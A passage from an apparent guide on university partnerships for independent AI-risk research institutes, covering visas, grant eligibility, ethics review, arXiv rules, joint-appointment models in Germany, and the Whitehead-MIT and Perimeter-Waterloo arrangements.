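Researchers with extraordinary ability can avoid the H-1B by applying for an O-1 visa, which has no annual cap and doesn't require a university sponsor. A university can also sponsor visiting researchers on J-1 exchange visas. In November 2026 a federal judge struck down a rule that would have limited J-1 stays to four years, according to the law firm Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Institutes in Britain have little need of a university for visas, because any employer can apply for a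 licence to sponsor skilled workers.

### Public research grants

Some public funders base eligibility on the researcher's post, and others on the organisation. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the main public funder of academic computer science in Canada, uses the post. An applicant for its standard Discovery Grants needs an appointment at an eligible Canadian university, normally for at least three years. The appointment must allow them to do independent research and supervise students. An adjunct professor can meet those conditions while working mainly for an independent institute.

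An adjunct title alone is not enough to apply for an NSERC grant. Many adjunct posts last only a year or carry no right to supervise, so a researcher who wants to apply should negotiate both terms before accepting one. The university receives and administers the money, which has to support research done in the university role. The institute gains funded students and collaborators from the grant, but it can't use the money to pay its own rent.

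UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, bases eligibility mainly on the organisation. It funds universities, certain public laboratories and independent research organisations that it has approved in advance. To be approved, an organisation has to show that its own staff can lead substantial research, which is difficult for a new institute with five employees and no track record. Until it qualifies, the institute can join a university's bid as a partner or subcontractor. A joint appointee may also be able to lead a bid through the university if their contract there makes them eligible.

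The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the most open of the three. It accepts proposals from American nonprofits that do research or education, including independent laboratories and museums, although individual calls can have narrower eligibility rules. The institute must register with the government and show that it can account for federal money. For a small organisation, that may be more work than the grant justifies, and taking a share of a university's award can be simpler. The university then does most of the administration, but it controls when the money arrives, and that control caused FHI a lot of trouble at Oxford.

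These rules matter less to AI-risk institutes than to most research bodies because philanthropists have funded much of the field, though they matter more to an institute that wants to depend less on a single donor.

### Ethics review

An AI-risk institute needs ethics review when it studies people, for instance by measuring whether a chatbot changes voters' opinions or helps novices plan laboratory work. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule requires an institutional review board to approve such research if it is funded or carried out by an agency that has adopted the rule. The board must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Some low-risk studies, such as many anonymous surveys, are exempt.

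A privately funded institute is mostly outside the Common Rule, though a few states have their own laws. It should usually get an ethics review anyway, because journals and AI conferences ask authors about ethics approval, and a board can't properly approve a study after the data are collected. Review also gives readers assurance about how the institute treated its participants.

The institute can buy ethics review from commercial boards such as WCG and Advarra, typically for a few thousand dollars. These boards apply the same federal criteria as a university's board. Both kinds of board have a reason to approve studies, since commercial boards are paid by their clients and university boards work for institutions that want their research to go ahead.

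A university's ethics board can review the institute's work under a reliance agreement, in which one organisation formally accepts another's review. A joint appointment is a weaker substitute, because the university will review what its employee does in the university role but won't automatically cover an institute colleague who interviews the participants. The university may require a separate agreement for that colleague.

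Neither kind of ethics board will address the danger that most concerns an AI-risk institute, which is the misuse of its findings. Under the Common Rule, boards should weigh the risks to participants but not the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board can approve a study of how chatbots help people to make pathogens because the volunteers are safe, without considering whether publication would help a terrorist. The institute needs its own procedure for deciding what to publish, with or without a university affiliation.

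### Posting papers on arXiv

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive that checks submissions for basic suitability but does not peer-review them. New authors need an endorsement for the subject area. Many used to qualify automatically with an email address from a recognised institution, so even a minor university post had some value.

In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an institutional address alone as sufficient for new submitters. They now need either an institutional address and earlier authorship of an arXiv paper in the same area, or a personal endorsement from an established author in that area. A university address therefore doesn't help someone who has never published on arXiv. An institute can usually solve this internally if one of its researchers has enough recent papers in the right area to endorse colleagues.

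Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Neither an endorsement nor a university affiliation exempts a paper from this rule. An institute that writes about policy may therefore have to publish an essay arguing for an AI treaty on its own website first.

### Journals and computing

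Publishers' contracts with a university define who may use its subscriptions, usually its current staff and students. A general affiliation agreement doesn't make the institute's employees authorised users. The university has to extend access explicitly, as Princeton does for the Institute for Advanced Study, and publishers may charge for it. An adjunct post often includes a personal library account, but using it to download articles for the whole office would normally breach the licence.

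Technical researchers will miss a university library least, because the main machine-learning conferences publish their papers free and the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, opened its digital library in January 2026. Researchers in law, history or international relations depend far more on subscriptions and books. If an institute has only a handful of them, buying single articles may be cheaper than negotiating with a university. A larger institute can follow Wallsten's plan and budget for its own access.

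Independent institutes can sometimes use academic supercomputers without a university affiliation. In the United States, the NSF's ACCESS programme gives free computing time to researchers at nonprofits as well as universities, whether or not they have an NSF grant. Canada's national system generally requires the lead researcher to hold an academic post, though an adjunct appointment may be enough. Both systems suit experiments on small or medium-sized models, but neither they nor an ordinary university affiliation would provide anything close to the computing power that leading AI companies use for training. An institute that needs capacity quickly will probably rent it from a commercial cloud provider.

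### Needs and substitutes

| Need | What a formal agreement provides | What one person's university post provides | What the institute can buy or obtain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the H-1B cap | Exemption for the nonprofit, if the agreement passes the affiliation test | A second job at the institute, for as long as the exempt university job lasts | Exemption as a nonprofit research organisation; O-1 visas for some staff |
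| NSERC grants | Not enough without an eligible applicant | Eligibility, if the post is long enough and allows supervision | No direct substitute; private grants |
| UKRI grants | A partner's or subcontractor's share of a university's project | Possibly the right to lead a bid through the university | UKRI approval as an independent research organisation |
| NSF grants | A share of a university's award | The right to apply through the university, if its rules allow | Direct application as a nonprofit |
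| Ethics review | Use of the university's board | Review of that person's own university research | Review by a commercial board |
| arXiv endorsement | Nothing | An institutional address, useful only with an earlier paper in the area | Free endorsement from an established author |
| Journals | Access for staff, if the publishers' contracts permit it | Often a library account for that person alone | Single articles, subscriptions and free copies |
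| Computing | Whatever the university agrees to share | Possible access to Canada's national system | Free time through ACCESS in the United States; commercial cloud services |

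## Setting up joint appointments

A joint appointment gives an institute part of a professor's time while the professor stays at the university. The university, the institute and the professor all have to agree to it, and a university can refuse, as Oxford did when GovAI's director sought a dual appointment. The parties also need to settle who employs the professor, who pays, who judges tenure and promotion, how the professor's time is divided, which affiliation comes first on papers, who owns inventions, and what happens to the post if one side withdraws.

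In most countries, universities negotiate these terms one post at a time. Germany has standard models, with published rules on salaries, pensions and what to do when an appointment fails. Those rules were designed for large, publicly funded research organisations, so a private AI-risk institute can't assume a German university would offer it the same terms, but an institute in any country can copy the clauses into its own agreements.

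### Who employs the professor

In Germany, a joint appointment makes a scientist a university professor and gives them a management or research position at an outside institute, usually nearby. The main guide is *Gemeinsame Berufungen von leitenden Wissenschaftlerinnen und Wissenschaftlern durch Hochschulen und außerhochschulische Forschungseinrichtungen* (2014), which includes a model contract. It was published by the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where the federal and state governments coordinate research funding. Herrmann (2023), in *Gemeinsame Berufungen im Land Berlin*, distinguishes the two common variants by whether the university or the institute employs the professor for their work at the institute.

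Under the Jülich model, the university appoints the professor and immediately grants unpaid leave. The institute then hires the professor on a private contract and pays the salary. The professor normally teaches two hours a week in term, compared with about nine for a full-time university professor. Because the professor is on leave, their rights in university governance are often limited, though the model contract lets them attend all committees as an adviser.

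Under the Berlin model, the university employs and pays the professor but assigns them to the institute, which reimburses the university. The professor teaches much less than colleagues do but has the same rights and duties in running the department. In a newer hybrid version, the professor also does research for the university, and the institute reimburses proportionately less.

Under the Karlsruhe model, the professor's work for the institute is a side job. The professor holds a full university post, with all its rights and duties, and the institute pays a separate fee. Civil-service rules usually limit side jobs to one day a week, which is very little time for running a research group. Some states also require professors to hand over part of their outside earnings unless the university grants an exemption.

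Under the Thuringia model, the institute is the only employer. After a joint selection process, the university gives one of the institute's scientists the status and title of professor, in return for at least two hours of teaching a week. The scientist doesn't become a civil servant and so earns no civil-service pension.

| Model | Employer | Who bears the salary | Rights at the university |
|---|---|---|---|
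| Jülich | The institute, while the university post is on leave | The institute | Often limited; at least an advisory role on committees |
| Berlin | The university | The institute, by reimbursement | Full |
| Karlsruhe | The university, plus a side job at the institute | The university; the institute pays a fee for the side job | Full |
| Thuringia | The institute | The institute | A professor's membership and title, but no employment |

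The Thuringia model probably suits a new AI-risk institute best. GWK notes that universities have used it when an institute's future was too uncertain to justify a job for life. It can also help with recruits from abroad, who may want an individually negotiated contract and would otherwise need five years' service to qualify for a civil-service pension. Thuringia, Saxony and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern have laws that allow it.

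At the end of 2012, Germany's four research organisations (Fraunhofer, Helmholtz, Leibniz and Max Planck) had 956 joint appointments with universities, about 60% more than in 2005. These made up over 2% of all professorships. The Jülich model accounted for 384, the Berlin model for 339 and the Karlsruhe model for 164, while the other 69 followed none of the three. Each organisation preferred a different model. Helmholtz, which runs large national laboratories, used the Jülich model for 270 of its 452 appointments, whereas Fraunhofer, which does applied research for industry, used the Karlsruhe model for 99 of its 174.

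These figures are old, and the legal rules in GWK's guide date from May 2013. The Berlin Senate has since reported changing the city's laws to accommodate both the Jülich and the Berlin models, so an institute should check the current law in its own state.

### One salary under two models

Money moves in opposite directions under the Jülich and Berlin models, but the cost to the institute can be the same. The institute pays the professor's salary plus 30% of pensionable pay towards the civil-service pension. If the professor teaches more than two hours a week, the university pays the institute 7.5% of the professor's total pay for each extra hour.

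Take an invented professor who earns €100,000 a year, all of it pensionable, and teaches four hours a week:

1. The university owes the institute for two extra hours: €100,000 × 7.5% × 2 = €15,000.
2. The institute bears the rest of the salary: €100,000 − €15,000 = €85,000.
3. The pension surcharge applies only to the institute's share: €85,000 × 30% = €25,500.
4. The institute's total cost is €85,000 + €25,500 = €110,500.

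| | Jülich model | Berlin model |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the professor €100,000 | The institute | The university |
| Settles the salary | The university pays the institute €15,000 | The institute pays the university €85,000 |
| Pension surcharge from the institute | €25,500 | €25,500 |
| Total cost to the institute | €110,500 | €110,500 |

If the professor taught only two hours, the institute would pay €130,000 under either model. The choice therefore depends mainly on which employer the professor wants and how much flexibility the institute needs over the contract. Value-added tax could make the Berlin model more expensive, but in 2014 GWK could not yet say whether the tax applied to the reimbursement. At the standard German rate of 19%, tax on the full €110,500 would add about €21,000, which many nonprofits couldn't reclaim.

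An institute outside Germany can use the same method. It would replace the pension surcharge with whatever the university charges for pensions, health insurance and administration, and agree in advance how much the university will pay for teaching.

### Who chooses and promotes the professor

GWK's model contract gives each side a veto over the choice of professor. The university and the institute advertise the post together and either form one search committee or have their two committees meet jointly. The committee normally lists three candidates. The institute's governing bodies approve the list first, then the university's, and if either objects, the process returns to the previous step. The university negotiates the professor's terms but needs the institute's consent to conclude the agreement.

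Joint selection protects both sides. GWK advises it partly because a university that helped to choose the professor will have an interest in keeping them. Joint selection also stops an institute from buying someone a professorship, which was the main worry when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) considered an affiliation with the Whitehead Institute.

### The Whitehead Institute and MIT

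Edwin Whitehead, who had made his fortune from laboratory equipment, wanted to found a biomedical research institute that would govern itself but be affiliated with a leading university. He spent years looking for a partner. Rockefeller University considered several degrees of involvement, from a few months' free help with recruiting to renting the institute land and reviewing any joint appointments one by one. After dinner with the dean of Harvard Medical School in October 1980, Whitehead (1980) noted that Harvard would insist on its normal search procedures for any senior scientist appointed jointly with the institute.

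Whitehead eventually reached an agreement with MIT, with help from David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in its biology department. Whitehead would provide $35 million for a building and equipment, $5 million a year in guaranteed income, and later an endowment. The institute would have its own board, and its scientists would also be MIT professors.

Many MIT professors objected to the proposed Whitehead institute. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Debates MIT Research Facility* reported that the institute's professors were to have tenure at both the institute and MIT, and that some faculty members thought the institute would violate MIT's academic integrity. The Crimson's *MIT Faculty Debates Proposed Facility* reported fears of conflicts of interest and other academic problems. Whitehead was the largest shareholder in Revlon, which then had a large healthcare business. The deeper objection was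 that an institute created by a donor would be choosing MIT's professors. MIT's governing board still approved the plan in December 1981.

The main safeguard was that MIT kept its own procedures for appointments and tenure. Whitehead could propose and pay for a scientist, but it couldn't make anyone an MIT professor by itself. Whitehead's first members also came from MIT's biology department, so MIT had already evaluated them.

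This addressed the fear that a donor's institute would bring in weak professors, but the donor could still influence which subjects MIT hired in. A department that accepts enough outside money for posts in one field will move towards that field, even if it would have been happy to hire every candidate anyway. A computer science department would face the same problem if an AI-risk institute offered to pay for three professors of AI safety. It could reject all the candidates, but it probably couldn't use the money to hire three database professors instead.

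The affiliation has lasted more than four decades, and Whitehead has become one of the leading institutes in its field. Its genome centre was among the largest contributors to the Human Genome Project. Harvard Magazine's *Genomic Joint Venture* reports that in 2003 Whitehead, MIT, Harvard and Harvard's hospitals announced a $300 million centre for genomic medicine. That centre became the Broad Institute, and Whitehead's genome centre moved into it.

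So the arrangement clearly didn't ruin MIT's biology department. Whether it skewed the department's interests is harder to tell, because nobody knows what department MIT would have built without Whitehead's money. Few AI-risk institutes could reproduce the deal, because Whitehead offered a new building, a guaranteed income and a Nobel laureate whom MIT already employed.

### Promotion after the appointment

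An institute that can veto a hire may still have no say in how the professor's work is judged later. If the university grants tenure, its committee will normally apply its own criteria. Even in Germany, where most professors already have permanent posts, pay rules have sometimes left out work done for an institute. GWK found that some laws allowed leadership bonuses only for professors who held office in the university, so a professor employed under the Berlin model could run a large institute without qualifying. Saxony dealt with this by naming leadership of an outside institute as grounds for a bonus.

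If the professor doesn't have tenure, the appointment letter should say which kinds of institute work count towards promotion, whether the institute's director will submit an evaluation, and who may suggest outside referees. It should also name one department as the professor's home for tenure. Otherwise each employer may assume that the other is looking after the professor's career.

### How the professor divides the week

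The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, an independent nonprofit in Waterloo, Ontario, shares its associate faculty with nearby universities, including Waterloo, McMaster, Guelph and York. These physicists hold ordinary university professorships but spend up to half their time at Perimeter, and they usually have a lighter teaching load. Perimeter also has its own full-time faculty, many of whom hold adjunct posts at a university so that they can supervise doctoral students.

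This arrangement gives Perimeter more researchers than it employs full-time, and it gives the universities physicists they might not otherwise have attracted. It works partly because the institutions are close together. McMaster is about an hour's drive from Perimeter, so a professor there can work at both in the same week. If an AI-risk institute in London appointed a professor from Edinburgh, the professor would probably make a few long visits a year instead, and a visiting arrangement might work better.

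A half-time post also needs the university's formal consent to reduced duties, because ordinary rules on outside work allow much less. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Balancing the Professorial and Professional*, Harvard limits outside work to 20% of a professor's total professional effort, and some of its schools are stricter. That equals the one day a week usually allowed under the Karlsruhe model. A professor who wants to give an institute more time than that needs a reduced university post or an agreement that the institute will reimburse the university for the extra time.

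A percentage alone is a poor guide to what the professor will do. Fifty per cent could mean half of every week or one semester a year. An institute that needs someone to manage junior researchers should ask for fixed days every week, while one that wants a book written might prefer a whole semester. The contract should also specify how many courses the professor will teach, how many students they will supervise, and which committees they can decline to join.

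### Affiliation lines

No general rule determines which affiliation a joint appointee lists first. Universities care how affiliations are listed because some rankings use them to allocate credit. The Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their papers in leading journals, splits an author's credit equally among all the institutions listed. Adding the institute therefore halves the university's credit for that author, whichever is listed first. Readers are more likely to notice the first affiliation, and some will remember only that one.

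A reasonable default is to list first the institution that paid for most of the work. A paper written on the institute's days with the institute's staff would list the institute first, and one based on a university grant would list the university first. This is more honest than always listing the more famous name first. If the university insists on coming first every time, the institute should count that as a disadvantage, particularly if it is trying to build its own reputation.

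### Inventions, code and confidential results

A joint appointee may sign two employment contracts that both claim the same invention. *Stanford v. Roche* shows how a university can lose sole ownership this way. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign his inventions to the university, then signed a second agreement at Cetus, a biotechnology company where he went to learn a technique. A lower court held that the Cetus agreement took effect first because it transferred his rights immediately, while the Stanford agreement only promised a future transfer. Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus's business, therefore became a co-owner of patents on a way of measuring HIV. Stanford argued that it owned the invention automatically because federal money had helped pay for the research, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2011.

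GWK recommends that the university and the institute agree on rights to inventions in their contract. This is particularly important under the Berlin model, where the university is the legal employer but most of the research happens at the institute. The model contract suggests that the professor's terms cover handing over results and inventions to the institute.

An AI-risk institute is more likely to produce software than patents. It and the university might agree to release all jointly developed code under an open licence, so that neither can stop the other from using it. But some of the institute's work can't be released, such as tests of an unreleased AI model that a company has shared in confidence. GWK's model terms also require the professor to keep the institute's confidential matters secret. Universities may resist a similar clause if it prevents students from publishing their theses,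 so it is safer to keep students off confidential projects.

### When one side withdraws

A German professor whose position at the institute ends usually returns to the university full-time. GWK calls this "Rückfall", or falling back. It happens because the university appointment is normally permanent, even if the institute appoints its directors for fixed terms. It has been very rare, with fewer than ten cases known to GWK between 2005 and its 2014 report.

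If the professor in the salary example returned ten years before retirement, the university would have to find €1 million in salary, not counting pension costs or pay rises. It would get a full-time professor for the money, but perhaps in a subject it didn't need.

GWK divides the cost of ending a joint appointment according to who caused it to end and who most wanted it originally. If the professor resigns from the institute, the university can withdraw bonuses, provide only basic research facilities and require a full teaching load. The two institutions share the remaining cost. If the institute changes its strategy or closes, it should bear most of the cost. The guide suggests a conciliation committee for disputes, perhaps with a retired judge as a neutral moderator.

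These rules assume that the institute will still have money after the break. Most German institutes in the system have government funding, but an AI-risk institute that closes because its only donor has left can't pay anyone. A university should therefore ask it for a reserve or a donor's guarantee, perhaps covering two years' salary. Without either, the university may reasonably offer only a fixed-term post or the Thuringia model, in which the university has no salary to take over. GWK points out that fixed terms on both sides remove the institutions' risk but make the job unattractive to good candidates.

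GWK barely discusses a university withdrawing first, because it considers the case hardly relevant. FHI's history suggests that an AI-risk institute should take the possibility more seriously. The institute's contract could require a year's notice and let the professor finish supervising current students. It should also specify whether the institute will offer the professor a full-time job.

Ending one post doesn't necessarily end the other, even after a finding of misconduct. In August 2021 a biologist resigned from the Whitehead Institute after an investigation found that he had broken its rules on workplace conduct, a finding he disputes. He was still a tenured professor at MIT, which put him on leave and carried out its own review. He resigned from MIT in April 2022. Each employer may need its own investigation, so the agreement should at least allow them to share evidence.

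### The case against serving two masters

In 2018 Facebook was recruiting leading AI professors who would keep part of their university jobs. The computer scientists Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros wrote an essay, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, objecting to a model in which a professor would spend 80% of their time at the company and 20% at the university. They argued that people can't divide their attention so neatly, that students and colleagues at the university would suffer, and that the company would gain influence over academic research.

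The argument about time applies just as much to a nonprofit. A doctoral student whose supervisor is available one day a week gets no more supervision because the other four days go to reducing AI risk. But the harm depends on how the professor's time is divided and who pays the salary. At Perimeter, the university still gets at least half of the professor's time. Under the Jülich model, the university gets only a little teaching, but it doesn't pay the salary and could use the money to hire someone else. The harm is greatest when a professor holds a full university post but is mostly absent.

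The argument about loyalty is weaker for a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and usually wants its research to be public. It still applies, because an institute may depend on one donor or may have campaigned for a policy that its professor's research is meant to evaluate. Harvard Medical School warns its faculty that outside employment may influence their judgement even if it is unpaid, and in many cases the warning covers honorary posts at other academic institutions.

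Outside loyalties might also damage relations between colleagues. Strategic Management Society's *From Corporate Allies to World Cup Rivals* describes research on footballers in five European leagues, some of whom played for opposing countries at the 2018 World Cup. The researchers suggest that outside affiliations can make people collaborate less with colleagues if they identify strongly with the outside organisation. The analogy with professors is loose, but a department might have one professor at an AI-risk institute and another at a company that the institute publicly criticises.

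Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, publicly defended dual affiliation. The most persuasive reply to the essay is that many of these professors would otherwise leave for industry altogether, and a fifth of a good professor's time is better than none. This reply is less convincing for a nonprofit. Few professors would give up tenure to work for a small institute with three years of funding, so a university that refuses a joint appointment can often keep the professor full-time. A nonprofit should therefore be more willing than a company to accept half or less of a professor's time.

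Serving two institutions is also normal in academic medicine, so it must be possible in principle. Harvard Medical School has more than 11,000 full-time faculty members across its teaching hospitals, many of which are separate nonprofits. But doctors who teach in a hospital often do both jobs at once, whereas a professor writing a report for an institute isn't teaching at the same time. And the medical school needs an office of lawyers and other staff to check for conflicts of interest.

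The essay makes a good case against holding a full university post while working there only one day a week. It doesn't show that an openly agreed half-time appointment with a nonprofit is harmful.

### Signs that a joint appointment is failing

The most common danger of a joint appointment is probably that each half-time job grows into a full-time one. Some duties take as much time in a half-time job as in a full-time one. If each employer expects six hours a week of meetings and administration, a full-time professor working 40 hours has 34 left for teaching and research, but a joint appointee has 28, about 18% less, even if neither employer asks for anything unreasonable. Early signs of trouble are that the professor does the institute's work at weekends or that the university hasn't reduced their teaching. The two employers should review the professor's total workload together at least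 once a year, because each sees only its own half.

A professor can also end up with no say in decisions at either place. Colleagues at the university may stop consulting someone who is usually away, and the institute may make its decisions on the professor's teaching days. This risk is inherent in the Jülich model, since leave often limits the professor's rights. GWK recommends that joint appointees be able to hold member status at the university under every model, and says that purely formal appointments don't serve their purpose. The institute also has to involve the professor, for instance by giving them a vote on its research plans and holding the meetings when they can attend.

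Promotion criteria can unintentionally disadvantage people who work on AI risk. A computer science department that counts conference papers may give no credit for a year advising a government, or for a confidential safety test that can't be published. It may also penalise a researcher for withholding a dangerous result. Work that combines computer science with law or international relations may have no obvious referees. A junior professor who notices this will sensibly drop the institute's projects in the two years before the tenure decision, and the institute will be paying half a salary for research it didn't want. If the department won't put different criteria in writing, the institute should offer the post only to people who already have tenure.

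## Setting up a degree partnership

An institute usually needs a degree partnership because it has no legal power to award degrees, and getting that power is slow and expensive. The Perimeter Institute has run one with the University of Waterloo since 2009. Its one-year master's programme in theoretical physics, Perimeter Scholars International (PSI), leads to a Waterloo degree, although nearly all the teaching takes place at Perimeter.

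### Who may award a degree

In Ontario, where both institutions are based, the law restricts much more than awarding degrees. The Government of Ontario's *Post-secondary Education Choice and Excellence Act, 2000* (2000) requires anyone who grants a degree, or who advertises or provides any part of a programme leading to one, to have authority from the provincial legislature or the responsible minister, even if someone else awards the degree. Providing a programme includes giving regular lectures or academic advice, admitting students, collecting fees, and supplying a classroom or library. An institute that lent a university its seminar room every week could therefore come under the Act.

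Under an exception in the Act, an institute may teach and advertise part or all of a degree programme if it has an agreement with an authorised body and only that body confers the degree. The institute should therefore sign the agreement before advertising for students. The partner also needs authority in Ontario, so an institute in Toronto could not teach towards an Oxford master's degree unless Oxford first obtained the minister's consent.

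An institute can award its own certificate, but it must choose the title carefully. The Act treats a certificate as a degree if it refers to a bachelor's, master's or doctorate, or if people would reasonably take it for one. "Certificate in AI Governance" would probably be safe, but "Master's Certificate in AI Governance" would not.

A private institute that wants to award its own degrees in Ontario can apply for the minister's consent. A provincial quality board, PEQAB, normally reviews the programme first. Consent usually lasts five or seven years before another review, according to the Government of Ontario's *Postsecondary degree authority in Ontario*. The institute must also give financial security to protect its students and arrange lasting access to their transcripts. PEQAB's summary of the rules, *Legislation*, mentions a 75-year retention period and an offsite backup. An AI-risk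 institute with three years of funding can't credibly promise to keep records that long, whereas a university does so routinely.

Other places have different rules. In England, universities often "validate" courses taught by colleges that can't award degrees themselves. An institute should check the law where it will teach and where its partner is based.

### How Perimeter's master's programme works

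PSI started quickly after the physicist Neil Turok became Perimeter's director in 2008. Perimeter Institute's *New grads, alumni, and instructors celebrate 10 years of Perimeter Scholars International* claims that the programme took only six weeks to launch, but that can only describe the early planning. Science 2.0 (2009) carried a press release in February 2009 that invited applications for a first class starting in August, about six months later. This was still fast for a university programme, probably because Waterloo already awarded a master's degree in physics and did not have to create a new one.

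**Application.** Students apply to Perimeter, which charges no fee. They submit a CV, transcripts and at least three references, and may have a short interview, according to the Perimeter Institute's notice for the *2026 Perimeter Scholars International (PSI) Program* (2025). Perimeter's *PSI frequently asked questions* reports several hundred applications a year for about 25 places. The class of 2019 had 30 students, chosen from more than 550 applicants.

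**Admission.** Perimeter selects the students, but they also have to enrol at Waterloo. Perimeter welcomes people who know undergraduate physics but have no physics degree. Waterloo normally requires a degree in physics or a related field, so Perimeter discusses any missing documents with shortlisted candidates individually. Waterloo also sets the English requirements, though Perimeter can accept someone whose score is too low if they take a language course.

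Waterloo seems to have relaxed an admissions rule for PSI. Applicants to its ordinary master's programme who studied outside Canada must submit GRE physics scores, according to the University of Waterloo's *Physics* page, but Perimeter makes them optional. This matters because 85% of PSI students come from abroad, according to a Perimeter Institute flyer.

**Teaching.** The students are at Perimeter from September to June. They start with core subjects such as quantum theory, general relativity and statistical physics, then choose electives in areas such as cosmology or quantum information. In one version of the curriculum, described in Perimeter Institute slides, students took 12 of 21 five-week courses. Short courses let Perimeter bring in physicists who could not come for a whole term. Ruth Gregory of King's College London has taught there since the programme began, according to Perimeter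 Institute's *Perimeter Scholars International, Undergraduates and Career Trajectories*. Perimeter's resident academic staff mentor the students throughout the year.

**Grading.** The Perimeter Institute wants to discourage students from competing for grades, so its staff assess them through oral interviews, homework and participation in tutorials, and every course ends in "credit" or "no credit". The University of Waterloo has accepted this system even though its *Master of Science (MSc) in Physics* (2023) required ordinary master's students on the same degree to average at least 70% and score at least 65% in each course.

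A transcript without grades makes a student's references more important when they apply for a doctorate. PSI students can get references from well-known physicists. A new AI-risk institute may have no one whose reference would count for as much, so it might do better to give ordinary grades for the first few years.

Each student also does a short research project with a faculty member, writes an essay about it, and presents and defends the essay in public at the end of the programme.

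Perimeter gives successful students a PSI certificate when the programme ends, and Waterloo awards them a Master of Science in Physics at its next convocation. Perimeter can't confirm that a student has earned the degree, and Waterloo doesn't confirm it until around the end of August. A student who starts a doctorate elsewhere in September should warn the new university that proof of the degree may arrive late.

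| Step | What Perimeter controls | What Waterloo controls |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Receives and assesses it | Nothing at this stage |
| Admission | Selects the students | Sets the requirements for enrolment |
| Teaching | Provides the courses and lecturers | Accepts the courses towards its degree |
| Grading | Assesses the students | Accepts "credit" in place of marks |
| Essay | Supervises it and organises the defence | Accepts the result towards its degree |
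| Award | Issues its own certificate | Confers the degree and confirms it |

Perimeter has a lot of freedom within this arrangement, but it needs Waterloo's consent to change the degree. When it wanted to offer a second year of research or industry internships, the two institutions made a new agreement, which they announced at the programme's 15th anniversary.

### What the graduates do

The first 28 students graduated in June 2010. Perimeter Institute's *2024/25 Annual Report Supplement* reports 445 graduates over 15 years, an average of almost 30 a year. Recent classes have been slightly smaller, at about 25.

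Perimeter Institute's *Perimeter Scholars International Graduates Inaugural Class* (2010) reports that some of the first class continued their studies at Harvard, Berkeley or Waterloo, while others joined Google or moved into climate modelling. Later graduates include a director of data science at a private equity firm and a sector lead at Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre. Perimeter's *Seeding the world with talent* says that a "significant proportion" have left academia, but gives no percentage. Perimeter chose which graduates to write about, so these may have done better than most.

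The evidence that PSI helps Perimeter recruit is stronger. In 2024/25, 53% of Perimeter's 78 resident doctoral students, or about 41 people, had come through PSI, according to Perimeter Institute's *PhD Students*. Perimeter estimates that a doctorate takes about four years, so roughly ten graduates from each PSI class of 25 to 30 must have stayed. Some of them would probably have come to Perimeter anyway. But the master's year gives Perimeter ten months to see how each student works before offering them a much longer place, and it gives the students the same chance to judge Perimeter.

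### What it costs

The University of Waterloo aims to provide, together with Perimeter, about C$30,000 in support for each Canadian PSI student and C$40,000 for each international student. If 85% of a class of 25 comes from abroad, the total is just under C$1 million:

1. The Canadian share of the average is 15% × C$30,000 = C$4,500.
2. The international share is 85% × C$40,000 = C$34,000.
3. Average support per student is C$4,500 + C$34,000 = C$38,500.
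4. Support for the whole class is C$38,500 × 25 = C$962,500.

Waterloo pays for the tuition scholarships. Perimeter covers travel, housing, food, books, student service fees and a stipend. The published amounts combine the two shares, so they don't show how much each institution pays. Waterloo's share may cost it less than its face value, because it can waive tuition without teaching most of the courses. An AI-risk institute should ask for a similar waiver. Otherwise it may pay a university full tuition for students its own staff teach.

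The estimate of C$962,500 may be slightly high. Waterloo promises the award to every PSI student, but Perimeter, in its flyer, promises full support only to "most". Students must also apply for outside scholarships, and Perimeter Institute's *PSI financial support* explains that part of any award they win goes towards the cost of the programme.

Perimeter had four teaching faculty members in 2024/25. If each cost C$150,000 a year, a figure invented for this example, teaching would add C$600,000 and bring the total to about C$1.56 million, or C$62,500 a student. That total would still exclude visiting lecturers, administrators and the time researchers spend supervising essays.

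Perimeter can afford this partly because it has long-term public funding. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a grant of C$34.4 million to Perimeter from August 2024 to March 2029, or about C$7.4 million a year. An AI-risk institute with a budget of C$2 million could not run a programme of this size without giving up most of its research. Cutting the class to five would reduce student support to C$192,500, but teaching would cost nearly as much as it does now, because a lecture takes as long to prepare for five students as for 25.

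### Supervising doctoral students

An institute can supervise doctoral students without running courses. Perimeter's doctoral students work at the institute but receive their degrees from a university where their supervisor has a full or adjunct post. In 2024/25 the partner universities were Waterloo, McMaster, Guelph, York, Toronto, Dalhousie and North Carolina State. Joint appointments and adjunct posts therefore give an institute access to students as well as professors.

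Perimeter Institute's *Expression of Interest for PhD Residency Award* required students seeking one of these places to apply to Perimeter and the university at the same time. The university had to admit the student to its doctoral programme, a Perimeter faculty member had to accept the student into their group, and Perimeter's awards committee had to approve the award. Perimeter could therefore lose a student it wanted if the university turned them down.

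The University of Waterloo has adapted some of its rules for students with Perimeter supervisors. Doctoral students in physics must pass a comprehensive examination, which tests whether they are ready for research. Normally at least two examiners must hold regular Waterloo posts, but Waterloo's *Doctor of Philosophy (PhD) in Physics* requires only one if the supervisor is from Perimeter.

The 2023 rules for Waterloo's ordinary master's thesis made a similar concession. A student with an approved Perimeter supervisor did not need a regular member of Waterloo's physics department on the advisory committee, but still needed one on the committee that examined the finished thesis. This is a sensible compromise for other partnerships because the institute can guide the research while the university keeps a say in whether the work deserves its degree.

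The institute may have to pay for several years of study. The University of Waterloo's *Perimeter Institute (PI) Residency Graduate Scholarship*, which Perimeter funds, leaves a student with C$23,000 to C$32,000 a year after tuition and fees, for up to four years. Over the full four years, that is C$92,000 to C$128,000 per student, before any tuition. In other cases, Perimeter may only top up what the university pays.

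Perimeter also has a less demanding arrangement for students it doesn't supervise. In 2024/25 it gave 35 doctoral and 18 master's students from McMaster, Toronto and Waterloo associate status, which let them attend its seminars and conferences and work with its researchers. A small AI-risk institute could start this way and get to know promising students without taking responsibility for their degrees.

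### Woods Hole and the Toyota institute

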